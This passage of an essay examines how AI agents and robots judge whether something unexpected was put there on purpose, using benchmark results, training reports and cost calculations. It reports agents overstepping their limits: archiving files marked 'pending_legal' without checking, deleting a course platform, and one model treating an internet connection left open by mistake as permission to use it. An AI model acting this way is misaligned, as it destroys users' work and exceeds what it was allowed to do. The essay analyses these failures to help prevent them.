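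These figures don't estimate how often agents fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. Suppose five models each independently fail 5% of ordinary requests. At least one of them would fail on about 23% of requests. If a benchmark kept only those requests, each model would fail about 22% of them. The selection here favored failures even more, because a language model drafted the scenarios and made them harder whenever the model being tested passed.

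The scores are more useful for comparing models. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios, but its successor GPT-5.1 passed only 20.5%. Extra reasoning time added about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but did not help the others.

In one scenario that most agents failed, a user asks for help with captions during a lecture. Most agents turned on captions on the phone, but the sound was going to an Apple TV, which has its own caption settings. Gemini 3 Flash checked where the sound was going and got it right. In another scenario, an agent has to archive old documents, some labeled "pending_legal". The agents could have read the labels, but 68% archived those files with the rest without checking.

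A third case is closer to the tap shoe. A user wants fewer distractions while reading, and the phone is playing ocean sounds. Agents treated the sound as a distraction, turned it off and did not turn it back on afterwards. Under the scoring rules, the sound counts as the user's choice, which is reasonable because a phone doesn't normally play ocean sounds unless somebody turns them on.

Deliberate changes are often easier to recognize in software than in a house, because an agent often knows what the software looked like before anyone changed it. Somebody probably changed a setting that differs from its default, but a user who still has the default may like it or may never have opened the menu.

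One of the benchmark's scenarios seems not to account for this. A user wants to share a pair of earphones with a colleague, and the phone's audio balance is set strongly to the right. The user might have chosen that setting because they hear better with one ear. To pass, an agent has to centre the balance so that both people can hear, but the scoring rules don't require it to restore the old setting. GPT-5 passed by centring the balance without asking why it was off-centre, which could leave the user with a phone that no longer suited them.

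### Rewarding agents for leaving edits alone

A coding agent can face this problem mid-task when it finds a file change it didn't make. The user may have just made the edit, or a failed program may have left it behind. An agent that expects the file to be unchanged may restore its own version and destroy the user's work.

OpenAI's system cards for its Codex models describe training them to avoid this error. While the agent works, a simulated user makes edits that conflict with what it is doing, and the agent earns a reward for leaving them alone. This gives the agent examples of unexpected changes that somebody wanted, which TIDEE's training data lacked.

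Such training could create the opposite bias. If every unexpected change in training comes from the user, the agent can earn the reward by never undoing anything, without learning how a user's edit differs from debris. It might then preserve a half-written file left by a crash. A fairer exercise would include both kinds of change and reward the agent for keeping the user's edits and removing the debris. The agent would then have to use evidence such as when each change appeared and which program made it.

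### When the odd behaviour is a fault

An agent may also have to interpret an environment that doesn't respond as expected. *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in text-based simulated tasks. In the household tasks, for instance, an agent can't hold two objects at once and has to stand in front of an object to use it. Nobody tells the agent these rules, and if it breaks one, the only reply is "Nothing happened".

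One model, the actor, chooses the actions. Every six steps, a second model, the thinker, reads the whole record, suggests what hidden rule might explain any failures, and proposes a new plan. The thinker is instructed not to assume that the environment is at fault.

With a trained thinker, the average scores of two small models rose, from 27.8 to 46.7 out of 100 for LLaMA3-8B and from 40.9 to 54.3 for Qwen2.5-7B. Runs took about 1.4 times as long. On a set of planning problems, however, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 25.4 to 20.9.

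It is unclear how much the presumption of a hidden rule contributed, because the researchers did not test the same instructions without the sentence about faults. When an untrained copy of Qwen2.5-7B acted as its own thinker, the average was 45.4, so about two thirds of that model's gain came from training the thinker. The researchers also did not include a faulty environment, so the presumption was correct whenever it mattered.

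If a cupboard door in a house won't open, Alice may have fitted a child lock, or the hinge may have jammed. A robot that assumes the door is shut on purpose will leave it alone. If the hinge has in fact jammed, the robot has inferred a rule that doesn't exist, and the shopping stays on the counter. But if the robot assumes a fault, it will pull harder and may break a lock. If breaking a lock is 50 times as bad as leaving a jammed cupboard shut, the robot should pull only when it is more than 98% sure of a fault.

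The presumption is cautious in this case because it implies a prohibition, but it becomes dangerous when it implies a permission. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, one model took an internet connection that had been left open by mistake as a sign that a real company was part of the exercise. Instructions not to suspect a fault would have made that error more likely. A better instruction might be to presume that an unexpected barrier has a purpose, but not that an unexpected opening does.

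Most of the rules in Chen and colleagues' household tasks are also physical limits of the simulation, so an agent can safely discover them by trial and error. But if a rule protects something a person cares about, a failed trial may do harm before the agent learns the rule.

### Checking, asking and leaving a way back

An agent in doubt can look for records of how a feature came about, ask the person, or take a reversible action. The best choice depends on how likely the person is to want the feature and how bad each mistake would be.

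Suppose the robot finds a paper napkin with writing on it. Throwing it away costs 100 units if Alice wants it, and leaving it costs 2 if it is rubbish. A question costs 1, because it interrupts her. The robot could also put the napkin in a box for her to look through later, which costs 3 if she wanted it left where it was and 0.5 if she didn't. If p is the probability that she wants it there, the average costs are

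throw away: 100p

box: 3p + 0.5(1 − p)

ask: 1

leave: 2(1 − p)

| Probability that Alice wants the napkin there | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Throw it away |
| 0.5% to 20% | Put it in the box |
| 20% to 50% | Ask |
| Above 50% | Leave it |

The middle rows change with the circumstances. If Alice is in a meeting and the penalty for a question is 2, the robot should never ask. It should box anything she has less than a one-in-three chance of wanting and leave the rest.

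Checking records before choosing one of these responses can improve the robot's decision. Suppose the robot estimates a 30% probability that the napkin is there deliberately, and asking has the lowest average loss at that probability. Its camera log may show that the napkin has been on the noticeboard since March, which raises the probability to 90%, so the robot leaves it. Or the log may show that the napkin arrived with last night's takeaway, which lowers the probability to 5%, so the robot boxes it. If these two results occur in proportions that fit the 30% estimate, checking the log reduces the average loss from 1 to about 0.5, not counting the effort of reading it.

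Researchers are starting to give robots such records. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) includes a tidying task in which a household memory specifies where belongings go, and the robot must not disturb objects that are already in the right place. *EgoAsk* (2026) cites methods that infer who owns an object from who carries it, and others that use ownership to limit what a robot may do with someone's things. With this information, a robot could treat Alice's papers more carefully than its own packaging.

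But a record of who made something doesn't show that they want it. Alice also made the crumbs, and the file that led to the loss of Grigorev's course platform correctly listed what Terraform had built. A memory of where things belong is more useful if it is complete and up to date. The researchers supply that memory in *RobotAgentBench*, but in a real house somebody would have to add the tap shoe to it.

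Asking users can provide information that no record contains. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* mentions systems that question users when their demonstrations are ambiguous. Collin and Ayub object that extra questions may not be feasible in real homes. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter did not let agents ask questions at all, because many automated assistants work in the background. They suggest testing separately whether an agent knows when to ask.

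The wording of the question also matters. Grigorev might have refused the command that deleted his platform if the agent had listed what it would delete and how old each item was. If a robot asks "Shall I put this shoe away?", Alice may say yes without thinking. Asking "Shall I move the shoe from the bookshelf to the rack?" gives her a chance to object.

An agent doesn't need to understand a person as well when its actions are reversible, because she can correct its mistakes afterwards. It can move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, or save a user's settings before changing them. But it has to check that it can restore the originals, because backups can be lost too, as happened when PocketOS lost its database.

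Keeping an object safe also doesn't always preserve what mattered about it. If a robot gathers the papers on a desk into one pile, it keeps every sheet but may lose their order. A photograph taken beforehand would help Alice put them back. It would not help people who leave things in sight so they don't forget them, another habit that Collin and Ayub describe. If the robot puts such a person's medicine in a drawer, they may miss a dose, and returning the medicine to the counter won't undo that.
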